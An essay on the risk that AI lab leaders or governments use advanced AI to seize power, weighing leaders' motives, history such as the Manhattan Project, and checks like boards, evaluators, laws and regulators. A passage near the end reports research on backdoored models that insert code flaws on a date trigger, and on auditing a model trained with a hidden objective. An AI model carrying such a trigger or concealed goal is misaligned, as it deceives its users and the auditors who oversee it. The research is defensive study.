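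The technology may also never become good enough. According to Forethought, all three dangers require AI far beyond today's, and two also require governments and armies to adopt it widely. Davidson adds that real armed forces wouldn't consist of identical robots obeying one model. They would use hundreds of different systems, which contractors and officers would inspect, partly because they already worry about Chinese spies. He thinks a company may find it impossible to control all of these systems secretly. That would be a serious obstacle for a lab leader but less of one for a president, who wouldn't need to act in secret.

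Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested one more reason for hope. If a lab leader can build a system that secretly serves him while seeming to serve the public, he should worry that it is only pretending to serve him as well. Filan imagined a leader who is 95 per cent sure of his system's loyalty, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that his coup puts the system in charge instead. Someone with a comfortable life might not take that bet. Davidson replied that labs may accept a similar risk whenever they release a powerful model, and that a company could have better tests than outsiders do. He conceded that fear of losing control of AI would make some leaders hesitate. It would deter Amodei, who often talks about that danger, more than somebody who thinks it is science fiction.

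### How likely is it?

Forethought's paper calls the risk of extreme harm "significant" if nobody acts, and argues that countermeasures could make it very low. When Filan asked how likely the various kinds of coup were, Davidson answered by comparing countries and leaders. The best-known estimates of AI catastrophe measure a different risk. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, for instance, is the chance that AI kills everyone, not the chance that a person uses AI to rule everyone.

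History is not much help, because coups in rich democracies are very rare but none of the plotters had AI. The alternative is to break the question into parts and multiply. For a successful coup by someone at a lab, AI has to become powerful enough, a small group has to gain sole control of it, somebody in that group has to try, and the attempt has to work. A fairly relaxed person might put these chances at 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.2, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. That gives

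0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. A more worried person might choose 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives 0.02, or one in fifty. These numbers are invented, but neither set is absurd, and the second result is twenty times the first. Even the lower figure would be alarming for an event that might be irreversible.

Better evidence could narrow some of the gap. Epoch's data on chips and leads bear on whether one group could gain sole control, and military exercises might show whether an attempt could succeed. The chance that somebody would try is harder to estimate because no lab leader has had the opportunity.

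## Would a leader with scientific motives be safer?

Whether a lab leader would seize power if he had the chance depends partly on what he wants. Someone who wants to know how intelligence works, and finds ruling people tedious, has less reason to try than someone who enjoys command. Many people would therefore feel safer if a scientist built AGI first. That is a good reason to worry less about a coup, but a lab can do a great deal of harm without anyone attempting one.

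### Character and weak rules

The character of a lab leader with sole use of an extremely capable model would matter more than a prime minister's does, because he would face few rules written for his situation. A prime minister who wants to jail her critics usually can't, because courts and newspapers constrain her, so she governs much like one who has no such wish. Without those constraints, the two prime ministers would soon behave very differently.

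The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found some evidence for this in a 2005 study of 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so if a country's economic growth changes sharply afterwards, the change of leader is probably the reason. Growth did change after autocrats died, but not noticeably after democratic leaders died.

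Growth is a poor measure of cruelty, the main concern of Althaus and Baumann (2020) in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They call people malevolent if they clearly have very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits, and that this helps explain the atrocities those men ordered. Mikhail Gorbachev and King Juan Carlos of Spain also rose to the top of autocratic regimes, but used their power relatively well.

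Althaus and Baumann admit that much of their evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for malice in leaders who killed millions, and may overlook it in leaders who did good. Political instability and extreme ideologies might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. Still, they think personality makes a substantial difference, at least in autocracies. They also think advanced AI would make it matter more, because a malevolent ruler with such AI might rule forever without anyone able to restrain him.

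This is a good reason to keep sadists away from AGI, but a leader with scientific motives can also be malevolent. He can love physics and enjoy humiliating his colleagues. Still, a curious leader has something he would rather do than govern. If he had too much power, he might gladly hand it to somebody else, as long as he could keep the computers he used for research.

Malevolence is also hard to detect. Althaus and Baumann point out that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries, and a clever person can lie on a personality questionnaire. They would like researchers to develop tests that nobody can cheat. But suppose one candidate in a hundred is malevolent, and a test flags 80 per cent of malevolent candidates and 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 8 who are malevolent and 99 who aren't. A board could use a positive result as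 a reason to look more closely at someone, but not to reject them.

No such test exists, and nobody can diagnose a lab leader from interviews. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends work on the problem only "sometimes", because it knows of fewer promising opportunities in this area than in its top priorities.

### "Technically sweet"

People who doubt that curiosity makes a leader safe often quote Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists built the first atomic bomb. In 1954 he told a security hearing that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded.

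Oppenheimer was explaining his views on the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a government advisory committee he chaired had opposed a crash programme to build one, partly for practical reasons. Nobody knew whether such a bomb would work, and Gordon Dean, who later ran the Atomic Energy Commission, testified that the attempt might have left the country with 20 to 80 fewer plutonium bombs. But Oppenheimer and most of the committee also warned that the hydrogen bomb could become a weapon of genocide. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He told the hearing that the world would have been somewhat safer if nobody had developed the weapon, but he couldn't imagine his committee writing in the same tone if it had known about the new design.

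The new design didn't make the hydrogen bomb any less suitable for genocide. If Oppenheimer described his own thinking accurately, the design's elegance weakened his moral objection even though the objection still applied. But he had a reason to exaggerate his change of mind, because his accusers said he had obstructed the bomb's development.

The discovery also gave people a reason to build the bomb regardless of its elegance, since the Soviet Union might make the same discovery. Hans Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he had started working on the problem in 1950 mainly to prove such a bomb impossible. Once it looked possible, he felt the United States should have it first. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a scientist to the same decision as curiosity can.

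*Rotblat Account* offers better evidence about curiosity, because Joseph Rotblat discussed the question with his colleagues. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had joined the atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Many others who had joined for the same reason stayed, most often citing "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought they should wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. The test took place on 16 July 1945, which left them three weeks to join that debate before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

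Rotblat was writing forty years later, and he was describing only the scientists who had moral concerns about the project. Some of them stayed because they feared for their careers or hoped the bomb would save American lives. He thought most of the others had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Love of research didn't force Rotblat to stay, since he remained a scientist and applied nuclear physics to medicine, but the project could easily do without him.

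Geoffrey Hinton has described the appeal of his research in almost the same words as Oppenheimer. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also said he didn't expect the field to reach its goal before 2070, which must have made it easier to indulge his curiosity.

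By 2023 he thought the danger was much closer, and he left Google to speak about it. The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024) reports that he has since become a public authority on AI threats. At a university class, he was asked about safeguards and replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six." His curiosity prevailed over his fears only while the danger seemed far away, and by the time it seemed near, other people could continue the work without him.

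Curiosity is most likely to make a lab careless when it trains models. A researcher who wants to know whether a larger model will have new abilities can find out for certain only by training one, and some of those abilities may be dangerous. But he can satisfy his curiosity without selling the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the launch that it gets harder to understand exactly what models can do as they become more capable. Cyprus Mail attributes the pace of such releases partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares, which seems a better explanation than curiosity.

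Competition has a similar effect. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, as saying that AI teams have more than once had to cut corners to launch before a competitor. A leader who cared only about knowledge might therefore train models more recklessly than a businessman would, but be more patient about releasing them.

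### Who controlled the bomb

Leo Szilard, Amodei's hero, learned that an inventor may have little say over his invention. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes how Szilard read in a newspaper in 1933 that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Six years later he persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

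As late as January 1944, Szilard was urging the American government to work faster. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he wanted atomic weapons used during the war because he thought the public would otherwise never understand how destructive they were or accept the sacrifices peace required.

Szilard changed his mind in the spring of 1945, when Germany was nearly beaten and he could no longer see what the bomb project was for. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls that because of secrecy, the president was the only person he was sure he could approach, but Roosevelt died before he could do so. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. Szilard feared that using the bomb on Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Byrnes thought the bomb might make the Soviet Union more manageable, and said Congress would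 want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Szilard left thinking that the world might have been much better off if he had gone into American politics and Byrnes had studied physics.

He then circulated a petition at the project's Chicago laboratory. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. According to the museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition* (1945), neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw the document before the United States bombed Hiroshima. After the war Szilard applied to work on peaceful atomic energy at a new national laboratory, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, still had enough influence to keep him out.

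Szilard failed because the project belonged to the government, which had paid for the work and employed the scientists, and the army held the finished weapons. The government could also exclude anyone it stopped trusting. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked even Oppenheimer's security clearance, as FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* recounts. According to The New Yorker, Hassabis has compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, which also belonged to the government.

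Private companies own today's frontier models, so for now their leaders make decisions that the government made for Oppenheimer. Altman or Amodei can decide which customers get a new model, whereas Oppenheimer could only advise on where to drop a bomb. Lab leaders therefore have more responsibility than he had, and their motives matter more than those of the scientists at Los Alamos did. When someone asked Altman at a lunch in December 2025 whether he felt like Oppenheimer, he replied that he felt the weight of responsibility, Cyprus Mail reports. Hassabis said earlier that year that there was "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading AI.

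A leader with scientific motives may not keep control of the technology. Max Tegmark told Pillay that some chief executives are having an "Oppenheimer moment", like the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* where the scientists watch the military take their bomb away. Tegmark was thinking mainly of AI that escapes its makers' control, but a government could also take over a lab. In either case, the leader's good intentions would have little effect on what happened next.

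The comparison with the bomb also fails because Rotblat could tell when his reason for working on it no longer applied. He wanted to deter a German bomb, and by late 1944 there was none to deter. A lab leader who says he must build AGI before somebody less careful does can always find a less careful company or country. He may never stop, even if he sincerely intends to once the danger from rivals has passed.

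### After the trusted leader

People who rely on a leader's motives also need him to stay in charge. Google refused DeepMind's founders the independence they wanted, and investors or a board can replace most chief executives. Suppose a leader has a 10 per cent chance of losing his job each year. The chance that he is still there after ten years is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so he will probably have gone. His successor would inherit the chips, the models and any special powers that people had allowed because they trusted him.

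Those powers would also attract different candidates. Althaus and Baumann point out that leaders chosen by lot would be malevolent no more often than anyone else, whereas fierce competition for power may favour ruthless people. Future lab leaders will face that competition, which the early founders largely escaped.

A good leader could use his time in office to limit what the next one can do. The dictator Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to continue his regime, but after Franco died in 1975, the new king used his inherited powers to help make Spain a democracy. Even someone with decades of political experience can badly misjudge his successor, and a lab's founders could choose someone who turns out worse than they expected. Power may also change what a trusted leader wants, even if he is never replaced.

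### Taking control to prevent harm

A kind leader might seize power to save people, a motive that a merely curious leader would lack. Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, and in 1931 he warned against scientists who love power. Yet after 1945 he argued that the United States should use its monopoly on atomic bombs to make the Soviet Union accept international control, threatening war if necessary. He thought a later war, with atomic bombs on both sides, would be much worse. In 1944 Szilard, too, wanted the bomb used because he hoped for peace.

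This danger varies with the scientific motive. A leader who only wants to know how intelligence works has no reason to seize a government unless it threatens his research, and one who wants to be the discoverer can be satisfied with the credit. A leader who wants his discovery used to cure every disease probably cares most about other people, but he also has the best reason to take power from them, because he may regard a slow parliament as the cause of thousands of deaths a day.

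The danger is greater when several labs are in a position to act. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act, even if all the others correctly see that it would be a mistake. Suppose five lab leaders each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they must take control, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

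1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Each leader seems fairly safe on his own, but the public bears the consequences of what the least sensible of the five decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give a lot of weight to the decision of others with the same information not to act. A leader who thinks his rivals are fools or villains will find this advice hard to accept.

A benevolent ruler would still be much better than a sadist. He wouldn't torture his opponents for pleasure, and he might give power back once the emergency was over. But he would decide when the emergency was over, and he could be wrong about that too.

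### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to such a ruler even if the ruler never made a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defends an idea he traces to ancient Rome, that being free means having no master. A slave whose gentle master lets her do as she likes is still unfree, because he could stop her whenever he chose. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and nothing forces him to take her interests into account, even if he never interferes.

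Pettit later used the example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores Nora and lets her do nearly anything she wants, but nineteenth-century law would allow him to forbid it. Pettit says she isn't free because she acts by his permission.

If a country's hospitals came to depend on one lab's AI, and the lab's leader could cut them off for any reason he liked, he would dominate the patients in Pettit's sense. Even if he would never cut them off, Pettit would think the patients had been wronged, because their treatment would depend on his goodwill and not on a right they could enforce. Only a limit on his power could correct this wrong, whether his motives were scientific or not.

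A consequentialist, who judges arrangements by their results, would ask how the leader's power had harmed the patients. If he is certain never to interfere, they get the same treatment as they would if he couldn't. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference more likely. On this view a leader's motives matter a great deal, because they affect that likelihood. A consequentialist might prefer a kind leader with unlimited power to a committee if the committee would take ten years longer to cure a disease.

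Pettit replies that if freedom depended only on the probability of interference, a prisoner could make himself freer by flattering his jailer. This is a good reply, since most of us would say that the flatterer is still unfree, even if he is more comfortable. People who depend on a powerful person do learn to flatter them. Hospital managers would hesitate to criticise the lab in public even if its leader didn't mind criticism, because they couldn't be sure of that.

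Consequentialists can count flattery and fear as bad results, so they often end up agreeing with Pettit. They still disagree with him about a leader who is known to be kind, will certainly stay kind, and has no effect on how anybody behaves, but nobody knows that much about a real person. Most consequentialists should therefore also want limits on lab leaders, though they would give up those limits more readily than Pettit would if the limits led to many deaths.

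### Which harms depend on motive

A leader's motives matter most when the harm is deliberate. They affect whether he tries to seize power, how he treats people if he succeeds, and whether he ever gives that power up. If the worst possible outcome is a cruel person who rules forever, keeping cruel people from leading AI labs matters a lot, even if one of them would be unlikely to succeed.

Motives have a less predictable effect on accidents. The higher of the two estimates given earlier put the chance of a successful coup from inside a lab at 2 per cent, assuming a 0.2 chance that somebody with sole control would attempt one. If putting a scientist in charge reduced that 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of a successful coup would fall to 0.5 per cent. But if his curiosity also raised the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10 to 12 per cent, he would be the more dangerous choice overall. These numbers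 are invented, and a scientist who was curious about how models fail might well make accidents less likely. The reduction to 0.05 may also be too large, because his motives don't restrain a deputy with the same access.

Some harms hardly depend on the leader's motives. A government can commandeer a lab whoever runs it. Customers who can't do without a company's AI must accept its terms whether or not its founder loves science. If several labs are racing, one patient leader can slow his own lab but not the others. And a thief who copies a model's weights can use them as he likes, whatever its developers intended.

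## Can institutions limit power whatever the leader's motives?

Companies require a second signature on large payments and send in auditors, so even a greedy treasurer has to behave much like an honest one. Institutions could limit the leader of an AI lab in the same way, whatever the leader's motives, by giving someone else the authority to block decisions. To judge such an arrangement, we need to know who can stop the leader, what gives them that authority, and what happened when anyone tried to use it.

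### Inside the company

OpenAI's non-profit board used its right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days because his staff and main investor sided with him. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success. State law makes them responsible for protecting charities' assets, so they could refuse to let OpenAI's non-profit give up control, and the company gave way. Their agreement with OpenAI may not last. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change it because the structure made a share sale difficult. Voters elect both attorneys general, and a successor might accept the change.

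OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) must also weigh the interests of people their conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if a company ignores this duty, not the other people affected, and shareholders in a listed company need stock worth about $2 million to do so. Anthropic's listing therefore made the duty easier to enforce, but only for shareholders, who usually want the share price to rise. Shareholders can also vote to drop the status, and xAI gave it up within about a year. The status protects a leader who chooses to put safety before profit, but does little to require that choice.

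Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more serious attempt to give outsiders power over the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. One is Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic says the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, and none may have a financial stake in it.

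The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors but pays it nothing. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), it would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. By October 2026 it had four of seven seats, but the blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, who was one of the shareholders' three, broke ties as chief executive, so he could win a vote even if all the trust's directors opposed him.

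The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to choose directors willing to do it.

Other people can overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points to a clause that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. It also notes that the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. According to loops, the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check these terms.

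The share sale in November changed who is likely to overrule the trust. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders were about to get extra votes for the first time, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Because of the founders' special share, investors alone can no longer win a general vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that issuing more stock won't dilute the founders' majority.

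But the founders, with the employees' help, can still threaten the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. If he is right, it is a better safeguard against a bad successor than against Amodei. Employees might refuse to support the founders. But many of them joined because they trusted Amodei, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in a similar dispute.

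In February 2026, the trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the decision or objected in private. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes will help him whether he keeps that promise or decides to break it.

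### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about as much access as employees have. The evaluators could watch a model in training, question the staff and find problems that no test of the finished product would reveal. But they would have no power to stop anything and could only tell the public what they had found.

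A month later the companies were still negotiating over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies wanted strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

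Labs have reason to worry that an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. But the details of how a lab trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. A lab that decides what counts as confidential can therefore suppress an awkward finding without admitting it.

The labs also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone doing this job should have no other significant business with the lab.

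Accountants learned the same lesson from Enron. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect auditors. Faculty may do honest and thorough work, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they have.

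OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with its own evaluators. It had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from employee-like access, since much of what they learn comes from conversation.

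Even completely independent evaluators would face another problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything outside the test. A favourable report may therefore reassure people more than it should.

On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's lab) signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and gives nobody the right to stop a lab. Still, a company that breaks its public promise will look bad, and US law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive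 their customers.

### Laws

Unlike a promise, a law still binds a company after its leaders change their minds. A law such as Illinois's can require outside audits, so a lab can't cancel them after an unwelcome finding. But if the lab is allowed to choose and pay the auditor, it can still look for a lenient one.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of that year. The law mainly makes information public, which helps journalists and legislators more than it deters companies.

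The European Union can do more. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act on the makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from these companies, run its own tests on their models and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which is about eleven days' revenue. The Commission has held these powers too briefly for anyone to know how boldly it will use them.

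But the Act exempts purely military systems, and the Commission has much less power over a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California. People who worry about AI-enabled coups most want oversight of these two uses.

### The regulators that leaders propose

In summer 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios compares each plan to an existing regulator:

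| Author | Model | What it could do to a lab | When it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | Block a release | From the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator | Review models before release | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Certify companies and countries, and use access to models and markets as leverage | Once enough countries join |

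Amodei's plan would constrain its author most, because a federal agency could block Anthropic's next model without the company's consent. It would do less about models the company never releases, including any it uses to build later ones. The FAA's record is also mixed. It let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best, and two crashes later killed 346 people. An AI agency would depend on the labs' expertise at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

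Under Hassabis's plan, Google could at first refuse a review. But an industry body can have real power. FINRA, for example, fines and expels brokers. Yet FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their authority. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind, so any rules would mostly bind Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

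Altman's plan would restrain his own company least, because it relies on the threat of losing access to frontier models. That threat could deter a country that buys the models, but not OpenAI, which makes them. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it can't force anyone to stop. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In the plan's favour, only an international body could restrain labs in every country.

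Musk has suggested that competitors test one another's models before release, according to Business Standard. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults. But they could also learn each other's secrets, would have a reason to exaggerate the faults they found, and might agree to go easy on one another.

Any of the three main plans could entrench the biggest labs, as critics cited by Axios fear. But labs already answer to officials in Washington. The Trump administration intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No law had been written for this purpose, so labs had no clear standard to meet.

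### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Most of these measures are meant to guard against unsafe models. Forethought recommends others to guard against people who might use AI to take power, and several of them resemble the treasurer's second signature. It says a lab's security should be good enough to stop its own senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without safeguards. It also says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.

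Another recommendation is to share the best models with several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole access. Legislators, courts and rival agencies could then examine the president's actions using AI as good as his. Anthropic and OpenAI already share dangerous models with chosen partners, but a partner whose access depends on the lab's goodwill isn't much of a check on the lab, so Congress would need a legal right to the model. However, giving more bodies access also creates more opportunities for theft.

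Labs could also let outsiders check models for secret loyalties. This is difficult because a model can behave well until a particular cue appears. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior.

A later experiment at Anthropic was more encouraging. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. If three auditors each had a 75 per cent chance of finding a secret loyalty, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only once in 64 attempts. But a lab could cause all three to miss it by withholding its training data.

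Forethought also wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or give an AI a secret loyalty. These rules would matter most once AI does the work of researchers who might have refused to help. Until then, human staff need protection. In 2024 Vox revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees who criticised the company could lose their shares. OpenAI dropped the terms, and Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. Anthropic then admitted that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

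SB 53 now protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect someone who tells an outside evaluator, who may be the natural person to tell once evaluators work in the company's offices.

A leader who wanted power could try to remove all these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but replies that he couldn't remove government oversight on his own and might never think of seizing power unless he saw an opening. It also argues that leaders should want such safeguards for selfish reasons. If five leaders each have an equal chance of ending up with decisive power, each has a four in five chance of living under one of the others. That argument will persuade them only while the race is close, so the rules should be made before anyone pulls ahead.

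### A CERN for AI

Governments could take frontier research away from companies. Hassabis, among others, has spoken in favour of an international laboratory modelled on CERN, which separates science from control. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, which appoints a director for a fixed term. The director can't sell discoveries such as the Higgs boson or decide who may use them. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

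An AI laboratory would find it hard to keep either rule. If it published a model that could design a biological weapon, anyone could use the model, and if it didn't, somebody would have to guard the model and decide who got access. The governments that funded the laboratory would also want military uses. The computers would have to be in some country, whose soldiers could seize them. Engineers could make seizing them less useful by encrypting the model and dividing the key so that, for example, at least three of five countries had to agree before anyone could run it.

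The private labs pose a harder problem. If they kept operating, the new laboratory would be one more competitor in the race. If governments closed or absorbed them, the new one would have a monopoly, which Forethought would accept only if it were necessary to reduce some other risk. Control by several governments would be safer than control by one president, since more people would have to join a plot to seize power, but if they did, there would be no rival laboratory to resist them.

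Governments tried something similar in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the two never agreed. Any country that led in AI would face the same demand to give up its lead before it could trust the others.

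A more modest laboratory might still be worth having. It could give scientists public computers and good models somewhat behind the frontier, where secrecy matters less. Companies would still control the best systems, but a researcher who only wanted to understand intelligence would no longer need to work for one of those companies.

### Who checks the regulator?

A body that could stop any lab at any moment would itself have enormous power. A president who controlled it could approve the models of a friendly company and block everyone else's. This is plausible because a federal judge found that the government had tried to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it.

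One reply is that the power to block a model is smaller than the power to use it, because an agency that can't run the model has no army of AI workers. This is true, but an official could offer a lab permission in exchange for a favour, such as use of the model.

A better reply comes from James Madison, who helped write the US constitution. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) quotes Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who want power. Ball argues that the founders therefore set ambition against ambition, and that the right aim for AI is a balance in which nobody dominates, rather than dispersing power as widely as possible. He also wants collective controls to be as narrow as possible. Ball works for OpenAI, which would benefit from narrow controls, though he was giving his own views.

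The labs' record supports Madison. A rule seems to hold when someone with independent power wants to enforce it. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 even though its charter supported it, while the attorneys general, who could turn to the courts, won.

Legislators could apply this to the regulator by dividing its veto among several bodies, such as a federal agency, a court and a panel of scientists. Suppose each would wrongly block 10 per cent of safe models and wrongly pass 30 per cent of dangerous ones, and that they make their mistakes independently:

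| Who can block a model | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models passed |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 22% |

If any one body can block a model, hardly any dangerous models get through, but a single corrupt official can ruin a company. If two bodies must agree, a corrupt official needs an accomplice, but more dangerous models get through. Legislators could combine the two rules by letting any one body block a release for a month and requiring a second body's agreement to extend the ban. A corrupt official acting alone could then delay a lab by a few weeks, which would be a serious setback in the race between labs, but one a company can survive.
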